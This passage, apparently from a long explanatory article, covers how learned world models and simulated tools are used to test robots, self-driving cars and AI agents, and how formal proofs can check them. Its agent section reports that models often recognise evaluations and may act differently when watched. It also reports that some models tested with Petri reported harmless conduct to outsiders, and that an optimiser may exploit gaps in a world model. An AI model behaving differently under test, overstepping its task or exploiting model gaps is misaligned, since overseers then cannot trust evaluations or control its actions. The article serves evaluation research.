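| Overall bias in success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Correlation of success rates | 0.860 | 0.964 |

The "real" results come from RoboTwin 2.0, a hand-written physics simulator, so the test measures agreement between two simulators. The test has only one baseline, and DreamTrue was trained on recordings from RoboTwin, which may have helped it.

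Ctrl-World showed 18% of the failed runs as successes. In a typical case, the gripper closes beside an object and rises, and the object floats up after it. Robot recordings are mostly of successful demonstrations, so the training data shows many objects rising with a gripper and few staying behind. Tu and colleagues found that all six of the older models they tested produced less accurate videos for failed runs than for successful ones. Part of that gap may exist because the failures came from a different collection of recordings.

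A learned simulator can follow commands accurately and still show implausible interactions with objects. Before DreamTrue received extra training on actions that nobody had recorded, it moved the robot's arm almost exactly as commanded, but people found an implausible interaction with an object in 48% of its videos of such actions. After the extra training, that share fell to 6%, and the arm followed commands about as well as before.

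DreamTrue's tiny overall bias is also misleading, because its errors nearly cancel. The model turned 12 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures, and about one verdict in ten was wrong. A simulator can therefore estimate the average success rate almost exactly and still be too unreliable for an engineer to trust its verdict on any particular run.

### When every policy is overrated

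A high correlation is compatible with large errors in the success rates themselves. Suppose that four policies have these results:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| B | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| C | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| D | 80% | 90% | 10 points |

The correlation compares each policy's distance from the average in the two columns:

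r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x is the real rate, y the simulated rate, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, 50 and 67.5. The real rates lie −30, −10, 10 and 30 points from their average, and the simulated rates lie −22.5, −7.5, 7.5 and 22.5 points from theirs. The formula gives r = 1500 / √(2000 × 1125) = 1, a perfect correlation.

This simulator is safe to use for picking the best policy, because D comes first in both columns. But a team that deploys any policy that succeeds at least 75% of the time in simulation would approve C, which fails in four out of ten real attempts. A simulator is *calibrated* if its success rates match the real ones, and correlation doesn't measure this.

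Real systems show milder versions of the same pattern. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of policy on four tasks with a physical two-armed robot. Scores in their learned simulator correlated strongly with real scores on every task, but on three of the four the policies tended to score slightly higher in the simulator. Wang and colleagues argue that this does no harm, since a policy that is much better in the simulator is probably better in reality too. Their argument is convincing for large differences, but the comparison included half-trained versions of each policy, and it is easier to rank a half-trained policy against a finished one than to rank two good candidates. The starting positions also came from the range that the simulator was trained on.

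If the relation between real and simulated success rates is a known straight line, a user can correct for it. In the table above, the simulated rate is always 30 plus three quarters of the real one, so a simulated 75% means a real 60%. But finding the line requires real trials, and the next policy may not fit it. In the *DreamTrue* test, Ctrl-World's line would turn a real success rate of 10% into about 18%, and a real 90% into about 91%. It overstated the success rates of weak policies most, because they had more failures for the model to turn into successes. A new policy that fails in a different way, for example by dropping objects instead of missing them, could have a different line.

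### Errors of the judging model

The judge adds its own errors to those of the world model. Suppose that it recognises 90% of successes and also passes 10% of failures. If the success rate in the videos is q, the judge reports

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

If a judge mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures, it gives a policy that succeeds in 20% of its videos a score of 26%, and one that succeeds in 80% a score of 74%. The judge's scores still correlate perfectly with the success rates in the videos as long as its error rates are the same for every policy. The correlation could drop if one policy fails in a way that the judge mislabels as success, such as leaving a cup just beside the plate.

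In RoboWorld's tests, the agreement between simulated and real rankings was sensitive to the instructions given to the judge, GPT-4o. GPT-4o judged success from the two fixed cameras and used the wrist camera only to look for faults in the simulation. When Jeon and colleagues let it judge success from all three views, the agreement fell from 0.970 to 0.862. The wrist camera moves quickly and sits close to the object, so its generated images contain the most faults.

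Saving computing time can also hide failures. GPT-4o scores the two halves of each run separately and skips the second half if the first was successful. Otherwise, the better score counts. A run therefore counts as a success even if the robot places a cup correctly after 10 seconds and knocks it over after 20. GPT-4o also receives only sampled frames, so it can miss a slip that lasts less than a second.

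A better judge can fix these faults but can't correct errors in the video itself. If the world model generates a video of a cup rising with a gripper that never touched it, a careful judge may notice the gap. If the fingers instead seem to close around the cup, the judge will correctly report what the video shows but still be wrong about the real robot.

### What a few hundred trials say about rare failures

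Most of these tests concern policies that fail often. In safety testing, the failures that matter may happen only once in thousands of attempts, which makes the number of trials needed and the errors in judging them serious obstacles.

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% shows that after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below about 3/n. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the rate is below 1%. A policy that fails once in 10,000 attempts would pass all 300 trials 97% of the time, so the test would rarely distinguish it from a policy that never fails. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

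A learned simulator makes large numbers of test runs practical. At RoboWorld's speed, 30,000 runs would take about 700 hours on one chip. But the runs only establish the failure rate inside the simulator, and when real failures are rare, even a small share of misclassified runs can far outnumber them. DreamTrue wrongly showed 11 of every 96 successes as failures and 12 of every 144 failures as successes. With those error rates, a simulator testing a policy that really fails once in 1,000 attempts would show about 115 failures per 1,000 runs, nearly all of them false.

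| In 10,000 simulated runs | Number | Shown as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that would fail in reality | 10 | about 9 |
| Runs that would succeed in reality | 9,990 | about 1,145 |

The simulated failure rate would be 11.5% instead of 0.1%, and fewer than one in a hundred of the simulated failures would be genuine. The error rates would differ for another policy and task, but false alarms would have to be about a hundred times rarer for half of the simulated failures to be genuine.

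The validation data have the same weakness. If a failure happens once in 10,000 attempts, a comparison of 540 real and simulated runs will probably contain no example of it. The agreement between HF-WM and real robots is thus evidence about common failures, such as choosing the wrong object or missing a grasp, but it is unknown whether the model would reproduce rare ones.

### Rare events on the road

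Waymo uses its world model mainly to simulate events that its cars rarely or never encounter. According to its February 2026 announcement of the model, engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can change what the car does, for instance to see what would have happened if it had driven on instead of giving way. They can change the road layout and the behaviour of other road users. And they can describe a change in words, such as different weather. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a scene with the camera and lidar readings that a Waymo car would have received.

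The earlier method was to rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions. Waymo says that such a reconstruction breaks down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because no camera recorded the missing parts. A generative model can fill them in, which is useful for testing decisions that the recorded driver did not make, but the model invents whatever the car sees there.

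Waymo's model is based on Genie 3, and the tornado and flooded street in Waymo's examples depend on what Genie 3 learned from a vast collection of ordinary video. Such video contains tornadoes but no lidar readings. Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar, so its readings from flying debris or deep water are probably extrapolated from much more ordinary scenes. If the driving software brakes for the generated tornado, engineers learn that it can react sensibly to something like a tornado. They don't learn how often it would do so in a real storm or, since they chose to generate the tornado, how often such storms occur.

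The announcement contains descriptions and example videos, but no measured error for the generated sensor readings and no comparison between simulated and real outcomes, which the top level of the admissibility ladder requires. Waymo may well have such measurements internally. Its published safety statistics come from crashes and miles on real roads, so its public case for safety doesn't depend on the world model's outputs.

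A simulator of unknown accuracy can still be useful for finding faults. If the software misinterprets a generated flood, an engineer can examine its reasoning, look for similar recordings, or stage part of the situation on a test track. A generated scene in which the car drives well is harder to use because it gives the engineer no fault to investigate.

### AI agents among simulated tools

Developers of AI agents use the same setup, with text instead of video. One language model acts as the agent, a second simulates the software and people the agent interacts with, and a third evaluates the transcript.

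An early example is ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) presented in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. GPT-4 simulated 36 sets of tools, including a bank account and a terminal, from written descriptions of what each tool does. The instructions in the benchmark's 144 test cases often left out something important, so that a careless agent might cause damage. In one version, GPT-4 also steered the simulation towards situations where the agent was likely to fail. According to the model that judged the results, even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of the cases.

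Human reviewers accepted 68.8% of the failures found by Ruan and colleagues as ones that could really happen. The researchers also reproduced, on a real terminal, six of seven severe failures from the simulated one. This is a good result for a tool meant to find problems, since a developer can read the reported failures and discard the false alarms. The 23.9% needs more caution as a measurement, because nearly a third of the reported failures may be false alarms, the researchers deliberately chose dangerous cases, and checking the reported failures doesn't show how many the judge missed.

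Newer tools leave more of the work to models. Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, starts from a short instruction such as "find out whether the model hides its mistakes". An auditing model invents a scenario and simulates the user and the tools, so researchers don't have to build systems such as a company's email. It can also rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A judging model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception. In Petri's first trial, on 14 models, some reported supposed wrongdoing to outsiders even when the conduct was harmless, such as a company putting sugar in its sweets.

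False alarms arise when the simulated software does something the real software would not. If the learned bank loses the 30 sent to Account B, the agent may notice the money is missing and send it again, and the judge may report an unauthorised second payment. Given how often language models got the stored data wrong in *EnvSimBench*, such cases are unlikely to be rare in long tests.

The opposite error hides dangerous behaviour. If an agent tries to delete a folder of customer records and the simulator generates a false permission error, the transcript shows no damage. A judge that scores only outcomes will pass the agent, though the real system might have carried out the command. A judge that also scores attempts would catch this failure, but not one that requires a situation the simulator never produces, such as a mistake the agent makes only when a real server responds late.

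### Agents that notice the simulation

An agent may also recognise that it is in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 collections, some from tests and some from real use, and asked the models which were which. Given a random example of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test example as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%. Models stronger than these 2025 ones may well do better.

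Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the agent does. An agent that behaves more carefully when it suspects a test will fail less often in the test than in real use. An agent that takes the situation for a game may instead do something reckless that it would avoid with real customers. Either way, the test does not measure how the agent behaves in real use. PolaRiS showed a simpler form of this problem in robot policies, which performed worse when images looked slightly unrealistic, even though they could not recognise a test.

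Realistic simulation reduces the problem, and a later version of Petri includes a filter that rejects implausible moves by the auditing model. But the details that give a simulation away are often the same errors that make its results unreliable, such as a balance that doesn't add up, a file that reappears after deletion, or a company whose documents mention only the temptation in the test. An agent that remembers such details well has an advantage over the model inventing them.

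Developers can estimate how many failures a simulated test misses by rerunning a random sample of its passes in the real software, on an isolated machine where mistakes do no harm. Rerunning only the reported failures removes false alarms but doesn't find missed failures. If 300 randomly chosen passes all succeed again, the share of hidden failures among the passes is probably below 1%, by the statistical rule of three. The sample has to include long and unusual sessions, where the simulator is most likely to be wrong. The reruns give no protection against an agent that recognises both the simulator and the isolated machine as tests.

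## Checking outputs against formal rules

Rerunning a random sample of results can show roughly how often a learned simulator is wrong, but it leaves the other results unchecked. If developers know a rule that the simulated system must obey, they can have software enforce it on every run. The table lists six ways to do this, the guarantee each one gives, and the condition for relying on it.

| Method | Guarantee | Condition |
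|---|---|---|
| Test each output against an invariant | No accepted step breaks the invariant | Software can read the relevant part of the state |
| Insert each prediction into a known equation | The error stays below a calculable limit | The equation is right, the start is exact, and errors grow at a known rate |
| Build a law into the network | Every output obeys the law | The law holds in the real system |
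| Have a language model write the simulator as code | The simulator passes its tests and always applies the same rules | The code contains the right rules |
| Let an engine keep the state and a network draw it | The stored state follows the engine's rules | The picture matches the stored state |
| Prove a property of a controller inside a learned model | No run inside the model breaks the property | The model is close enough to reality |

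### Testing invariants

In the two-account bank, a few lines of ordinary code can add the balances after each transfer and compare the sum with the earlier total. If the network predicts balances of 70 and 50, the sum is 120 instead of 150, and the code can block the output before an agent acts on it. The software could then get another prediction from the network, pass the step to a slower program that the developers trust, or end the run.

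Wrong outputs can still pass an invariant check. Suppose a network simulating a bank is given a transfer of 30 from account A to account B, but takes the 30 from A and credits it to account C. The total balance hasn't changed, so a check on the total would miss the error. A further rule, that accounts not named in a transfer must stay the same, would catch it. But if the developers keep adding rules until only one next state is possible, they have written the simulator by hand and no longer need the network. Invariant checks are most useful when people know some of a system's rules but not all of them.

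The check also requires numerical values to sum, which most learned video simulators don't output. Vision software can estimate positions and speeds from the generated frames, but its errors then affect the check's result.

### Inserting a prediction into the equation

When a physical system has a known equation, software can insert the predicted solution into it and measure how far the two sides differ. This difference is the *residual*, and it usually takes much less computation than solving the equation. Suppose a quantity u starts at 1 and obeys

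u′ = λu

where u′ is its rate of change and λ is a constant. A network predicts the curve û, which starts at exactly 1, and software finds that û′ and λû never differ by more than 0.01. If E is the error, û − u, then E′ = λE + r, where r is the residual. Solving this for the worst case gives

|E(t)| ≤ 0.01 · (exp(λt) − 1) / λ

| Time | Largest error for u′ = −u | Largest error for u′ = u |
|---|---|---|
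| 1 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.0099 | 1.47 |
| 10 | just under 0.01 | 220 |

In the first equation, old errors fade as new ones enter, so the total never exceeds 0.01. In the second, every error keeps growing, but the true solution grows too. It reaches about 148 at time 5, so an error of 1.47 is still only about 1% of it. In a weather forecast, by contrast, small errors grow while the winds stay within their usual range. After enough time, the error can be as large as the weather's normal variation, so a small residual is poor evidence that the forecast is still accurate.

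The prediction must also start at exactly the right value. A prediction of zero at all times has a residual of zero in both equations, although the true solution starts at 1. The residual must stay small at every moment, and software that measures it at 1,000 moments could miss a spike between two of them. For more complicated equations, someone must work out how fast errors can grow, and the only provable rate may be so high that the resulting limit on the error is useless.

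### Laws built into the network

Developers can also design a network so that it can't produce certain errors. In a learned simulator of a bank, for example, the network might output only the amount to move between two accounts, m. Ordinary code then subtracts m from one account and adds it to the other, so the total stays the same whatever m is, even before training. The same design works for heat or water in a grid of boxes. The network predicts the flow between neighbouring boxes, and whatever leaves one box enters the next.

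This guarantee holds even for inputs unlike anything in the training data, which a penalty during training can't ensure. But it covers only the total. If the network outputs 10 for a transfer of 30, the balances become 90 and 60, and both are wrong.

Another design lets the network predict freely and then corrects its output to fit the rule. Suppose the balances of Accounts A and B must total 150, and the network predicts 70 for A, which is correct, and 50 for B, which should be 80. The smallest correction adds 15 to each, giving 85 and 65. The total is now right, but both balances are wrong. A test of the total will always pass after the correction, so it can no longer detect the network's errors. Developers who use this method should record the size of each correction, since a large one shows that the network made a large error.

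A law built into a network is harmful if the real system doesn't obey it. If the real bank charges a fee of 1 per transfer, the total in the two accounts falls, and a network built to keep that total fixed can't learn this, however many logs it trains on. The developers would have to add a third account that receives the fees.

### Simulators written by a language model

A *code world model* is a simulator written as readable program code, usually by a language model. (Meta's CWM, despite its name, is not one.) *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early method in which a language model repeatedly revises a Python program using feedback from the environment. According to the paper, code alone often fails to cover everything an environment can do.

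In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write code to simulate ten two-player games. They invented four of the games so that these could not have appeared in its training data. Gemini received the written rules and recordings of five randomly played matches for each game, and wrote functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state and determine when the game ends. Software turned each recorded step into tests and sent the error messages from failed tests back to Gemini, which revised the code until every test passed or the budget ran out.

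A conventional search algorithm chose each move by running 1,000 simulations in this code. This agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing without the code in nine of the ten games. In the five games where players can see everything, the code was correct, and the agent played about as well as one that searched in the original game program.

Gin rummy, a card game with several stages of scoring, was too complicated to model accurately in code. After 500 calls to Gemini, the code predicted only 75% or 79% of new steps correctly (the paper gives both figures). The agent still beat Gemini, mainly because Gemini played badly.

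Hidden cards create a further problem because the search has to start from a complete state, so Gemini wrote another function to propose hidden cards and moves that would explain what the player has seen. Lehrach and colleagues ran the experiment once with recordings that included the hidden information and once with recordings that left it out. The table shows how often the proposals fitted the player's observations in new games.

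| Game | Hidden information in the recordings | No hidden information in the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 100% | 97% |
| Quadranto | 99% | 95% |
| Bargaining | 100% | 67% |
| Gin rummy | 54% | 10% |

A proposal can also fit the observations and still be wrong. If a player sees only that an opponent folded, many hands could explain the fold, and the tests don't check whether the function proposes each hand as often as it occurs. When the recordings contain no hidden information, the tests can't compare the code's hidden states with the real ones, so code with wrong rules for the unseen cards could pass.

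### Written rules and unknown rules

Schwoebel and colleagues built OpenWorld, a software framework for code world models, and used it to compare code with step-by-step prediction in three small worlds with known rules, such as the workload of a software team. A 7-billion-parameter language model either wrote each world's rules once as a program or predicted every next state itself. The programs exactly reproduced all 24 test rollouts of 20 steps, and the step-by-step predictions reproduced none. In the software-team world, the program ran about 15,000 steps per second, while the language model took about three seconds per step.

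The programs did this well because the model had the complete written rules. When it had to infer the rules of the software-team world from recorded steps alone, its programs answered only 43% of the test questions correctly, compared with 100% with the written rules. A model with 30 billion parameters reproduced about 90% of the recorded steps but scored 33% on the test.

Part of the problem was that the recordings came from random actions, which seldom fully reveal a rule that takes effect only above a threshold. In the software-team world, for example, shortcuts build up "debt", and the number of new bugs is the debt divided by four, rounded down. A debt below 4 causes no bugs, so a recording in which the debt stays that low doesn't reveal the rule.

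In another experiment, software kept a list of 108 possible sets of rules for this world and always took the action that best separated the sets still consistent with the evidence. It identified each of five hidden sets of rules, after 11 steps on average, whereas random actions never identified two of the five. The method works only if the right rules are on the list.

Even when given complete written rules, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote less accurate programs as more of the rules interacted. Its programs answered every test question correctly with 4 interacting rules, but only 53% with 8 and 15% with 16. Larger models would probably handle more interacting rules, since this one was small enough to run on a laptop.

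When no correct program is available for comparison, developers can have a language model write the simulator several times and look for disagreements between the versions. In a trial with 30 programs, checking for disagreement with the majority flagged every error and raised no false alarms. This check would miss an error that most of the programs share, for example if the written rules contain an ambiguous sentence that the model misreads the same way each time.

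### A missing rule that decides games

A code world model can pass all its tests and still lack an important rule. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows this with a small board game. Aguilar Martín added a rule that decides some games by the pieces left on the board when play reaches a limit, then left that rule out of the description given to the language model. The rule decides 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones.

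Random test games can easily miss such a rule. The chance that none of them triggers it is 88% for 5 games, 8% for 100 and 0.6% for 200. If none does, a program without the rule can still score 100%.

To measure the damage, Aguilar Martín used a hand-made agent that played as if it had the incomplete program. More than 98% of the states it considered were correct, but it scored only 40.4% over 4,800 games against an opponent with the full rules, counting draws as half a win. Two agents with the full rules scored about even against each other. The agent's few errors came in the positions that decided games. A simulator made of readable code can therefore have the same weakness as logs with too little hard braking.

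More test games would usually expose the missing rule, but none of the GPT-5-series models tested inferred it and added it to the program, even when the recorded games included examples of it at work. They coded only the rules they had been given. Completing the written description worked better than supplying more examples.

The test games should also resemble the games that the agent will play. In another game, *Beacon*, a deliberately faulty program passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault. That planner used the true rules, so only testers who already have the real game or a trusted copy can use this remedy.

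### An engine for the state and a network for the picture

Code world models represent the world as named quantities, not realistic images, so *Code World Model* (2026) adds a video model to produce the images. A language model writes and revises the program that tracks the state of the world. From this state, the program computes a rough picture of the scene, called a proxy, and the video model turns the proxy and a text description into realistic frames. The researchers first considered describing the state to the video model in structured text but found practical limits. The proxy directly specifies where each object should appear.

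If a player closes a door in such a world, the program stores that fact and the door stays closed for as long as the program runs, so the network doesn't need to store it. The network may still draw the door open by mistake, and an agent that learns from images observes only the drawn door. The agent could then learn something false about doors even though the stored state was always correct.

When a program stores the state of a world and a neural network draws it, testers can measure the network's mistakes by comparing each frame with the stored state. This gives even an invented world a ground truth. Genie 4 has no such record, so testers can't check, for example, how many towers its castle should have. NeuralGCM also splits the work between a program and a network, but its network computes part of the physics instead of drawing the picture.

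A game engine can also check scenes generated by a network. *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine* proposes using an engine to test a scene for collisions, workable physics and whether a player can move around it, while a human developer decides whether to accept the scene. The results would serve as a reward for training the generator. Human judgement is needed because a scene can pass every engine test and still make no sense as a place, for example if it has a kitchen that can only be entered through a cupboard.

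### Proofs about a controller

*Reachability analysis* can prove that a controller is safe for a range of starting conditions, including ones that nobody has simulated. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, applied it to controllers that act on camera images, such as one that brakes a car behind a stopped vehicle. The car's motion follows a known formula, but no formula describes what the camera will see from each position. They therefore trained a small network to generate the camera image for any state, and used it in place of the camera.

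At each step, the new state is

s′ = f(s, C(P(s)))

where P draws the image, C is the controller and f is the formula for the car's motion. Suppose the car starts 6.0 to 6.2 metres from the obstacle at 6.0 to 6.2 metres per second. Software calculates limits on every image P can draw for these states, and from them limits on the controller's braking command, say 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the car slows by 9 times the command plus 0.4 metres per second each second, its deceleration is between 4.9 and 6.7. After a tenth of a second, the limits are as follows.

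| | Smallest possible value | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 6.0 − 0.62 = 5.38 m | 6.2 − 0.60 = 5.60 m |
| Speed | 6.0 − 0.67 = 5.33 m/s | 6.2 − 0.49 = 5.71 m/s |

The software repeats this for 20 steps, starting each step from the previous pair of ranges. If the smallest possible distance never falls below zero, no car that starts within the original ranges can hit the obstacle during those two seconds. The calculated ranges may be too wide, but they include every state the model can reach. The method can therefore fail to prove that a safe controller is safe, but it can't certify an unsafe one.

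The software can't prove anything if its ranges widen too fast, and in these experiments the image network caused most of the widening. Earlier image generators took random numbers as an extra input, so the software had to allow for every image those numbers could produce. Geng and colleagues removed the random input, which left one image for each state and made the final ranges 1.9 to 69 times narrower. They also split large starting ranges into smaller ones. Within a fixed computing time, their method gave a definite result for about 92% of the starting conditions for balancing a pole on a cart, but only 44% for the car with uncertain brakes.

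A network that generates one image per state can't represent changes in weather or light. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lets a few physical conditions, such as lighting, vary within stated ranges, so that a proof covers every combination of these conditions. The paper divides a braking car's possible distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells.

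| Image generator | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier one, in greyscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New world model, in colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Full braking slows this car by only 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from top speed. By the same formula, a crash is unavoidable from roughly 31% of the starting conditions, so the crashes don't show that the controller is bad. Almost all of the unresolved cells were ones the researchers had not yet analysed.

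The proofs still take a lot of computation, even for images only 32 pixels on each side. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues also had to replace the network that estimates distance from the image with a smaller, simpler one. The original was off by 0.17 metres on average and the replacement by 0.38. But in about 10 GPU-hours, they could prove 120 cells safe with the replacement and only 10 with the original. A developer may have to choose between a controller that estimates distance accurately and one that is easier to prove safe.

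Neither study proves anything about a real car. Both used simulated cameras, and both groups acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that their image network matches the camera it replaces. If someone could show that the controller's commands for the real and generated images of the same state never differ by more than 0.02, the software could widen the range of commands from 0.5–0.7 to 0.48–0.72, and the proof would then cover the real camera. Tests on sample images give only an average difference. Conformal prediction could give a limit that holds with a stated probability, but the proof would then be probabilistic too.

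### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed formal proofs as the basis for trusting powerful AI systems. The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

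"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" uses "world model" for any mathematical description of how an AI system affects the outside world, and ranks these models on a scale from 0 to 5. A trained black-box simulator, such as a video model, is at level 1. Explicit models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved to be sound simplifications of fundamental physical laws are at level 4.

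Suppose an AI agent pays bills from a bank account. The world model might include the bank's transfer rules and a fee of between 0 and 5 per payment, and the specification might require that the balance never drop below zero. If the agent's code always leaves at least 5 in the account before the fee is deducted, a verifier can prove that the agent meets the specification for every fee in that range.

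### When the model is wrong

If the real bank charges 6, the balance falls to −1. The proof is still correct, because it only covered fees of up to 5. The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof about a model applies to the world only as far as the model is right. The objection matters most where nobody can write a good model, for example of how a crowd will react to a rumour or how a new drug will affect every patient.

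Optimisation makes the problem worse. An AI system that searches for the most profitable plan with a proof of safety may find one whose proof holds only because the model omits a danger. This is model exploitation again, and the proof can't prevent it because the plan is safe inside the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues promise a guarantee only relative to the world model, so they don't dispute the basic point. Nora Ammann, a co-author, now directs a British research programme based on these ideas. Ammann's May 2026 thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, describes several measures that partly answer the objection.

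One approach is to build uncertainty into the model. For example, a proof that holds for every bank fee from 0 to 50 covers many more banks than one that holds only for fees up to 5. Probabilities or sets of rival models can also represent uncertainty. But the agent must then act more cautiously, in this case by leaving 50 in the account to cover the largest possible fee. If the model allowed for every conceivable event, almost no useful action would be provably safe.

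Software can also monitor the system while it runs, compare what happens with what the model allows, and raise an alarm when they conflict so that a simpler, safer controller can take over. This would catch a fee of 6 after the first payment. Monitoring works only if the conflict appears before serious harm, and an explosion may be the first observation that contradicts a model of a chemical plant.

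Ammann also expects AI to do most of the work of writing proofs, leaving people to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. An assumption such as "the fee is at most 5" is easy to read and challenge, but nobody can find the corresponding assumption in the weights of a video model. This is a strong argument for explicit models over learned ones. However, an auditor can easily overlook something the list of assumptions leaves out, such as the bank's right to freeze the account.

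Delgrange proposes a similar answer for learned models, though it is a research agenda and not yet a tested method. The agent would keep estimating its model's error as it learns, and the verifier would not certify routes with too little data, such as the warehouse shortcut.

These answers greatly weaken the objection for a narrow, engineered system, where experts can list most of what could go wrong and set generous margins. They barely weaken it for a general-purpose AI system that acts among people, because nobody can say how large the set of possibilities would have to be.

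### Where the programme stands

Safeguarded AI is a programme run by ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies the AI's outputs before anyone uses them.

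In November 2025, the programme dropped its plan to fund a dedicated team to develop AI systems for this workflow. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to its mathematical tools, which are to be open source.

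According to Ammann, the programme has also shifted its goal to making society more resilient, because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Its initial focus is cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. By May 2026, the programme had committed all its funding for tools but not all its funding for applications. It is due to end in late 2027.

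These methods suit cybersecurity because people wrote the rules that software follows, and a model of a firewall's code can be nearly complete. A verified firewall would be valuable, but it would be only weak evidence that anyone can prove an AI system safe in a hospital or a city, where most of the rules are unknown.
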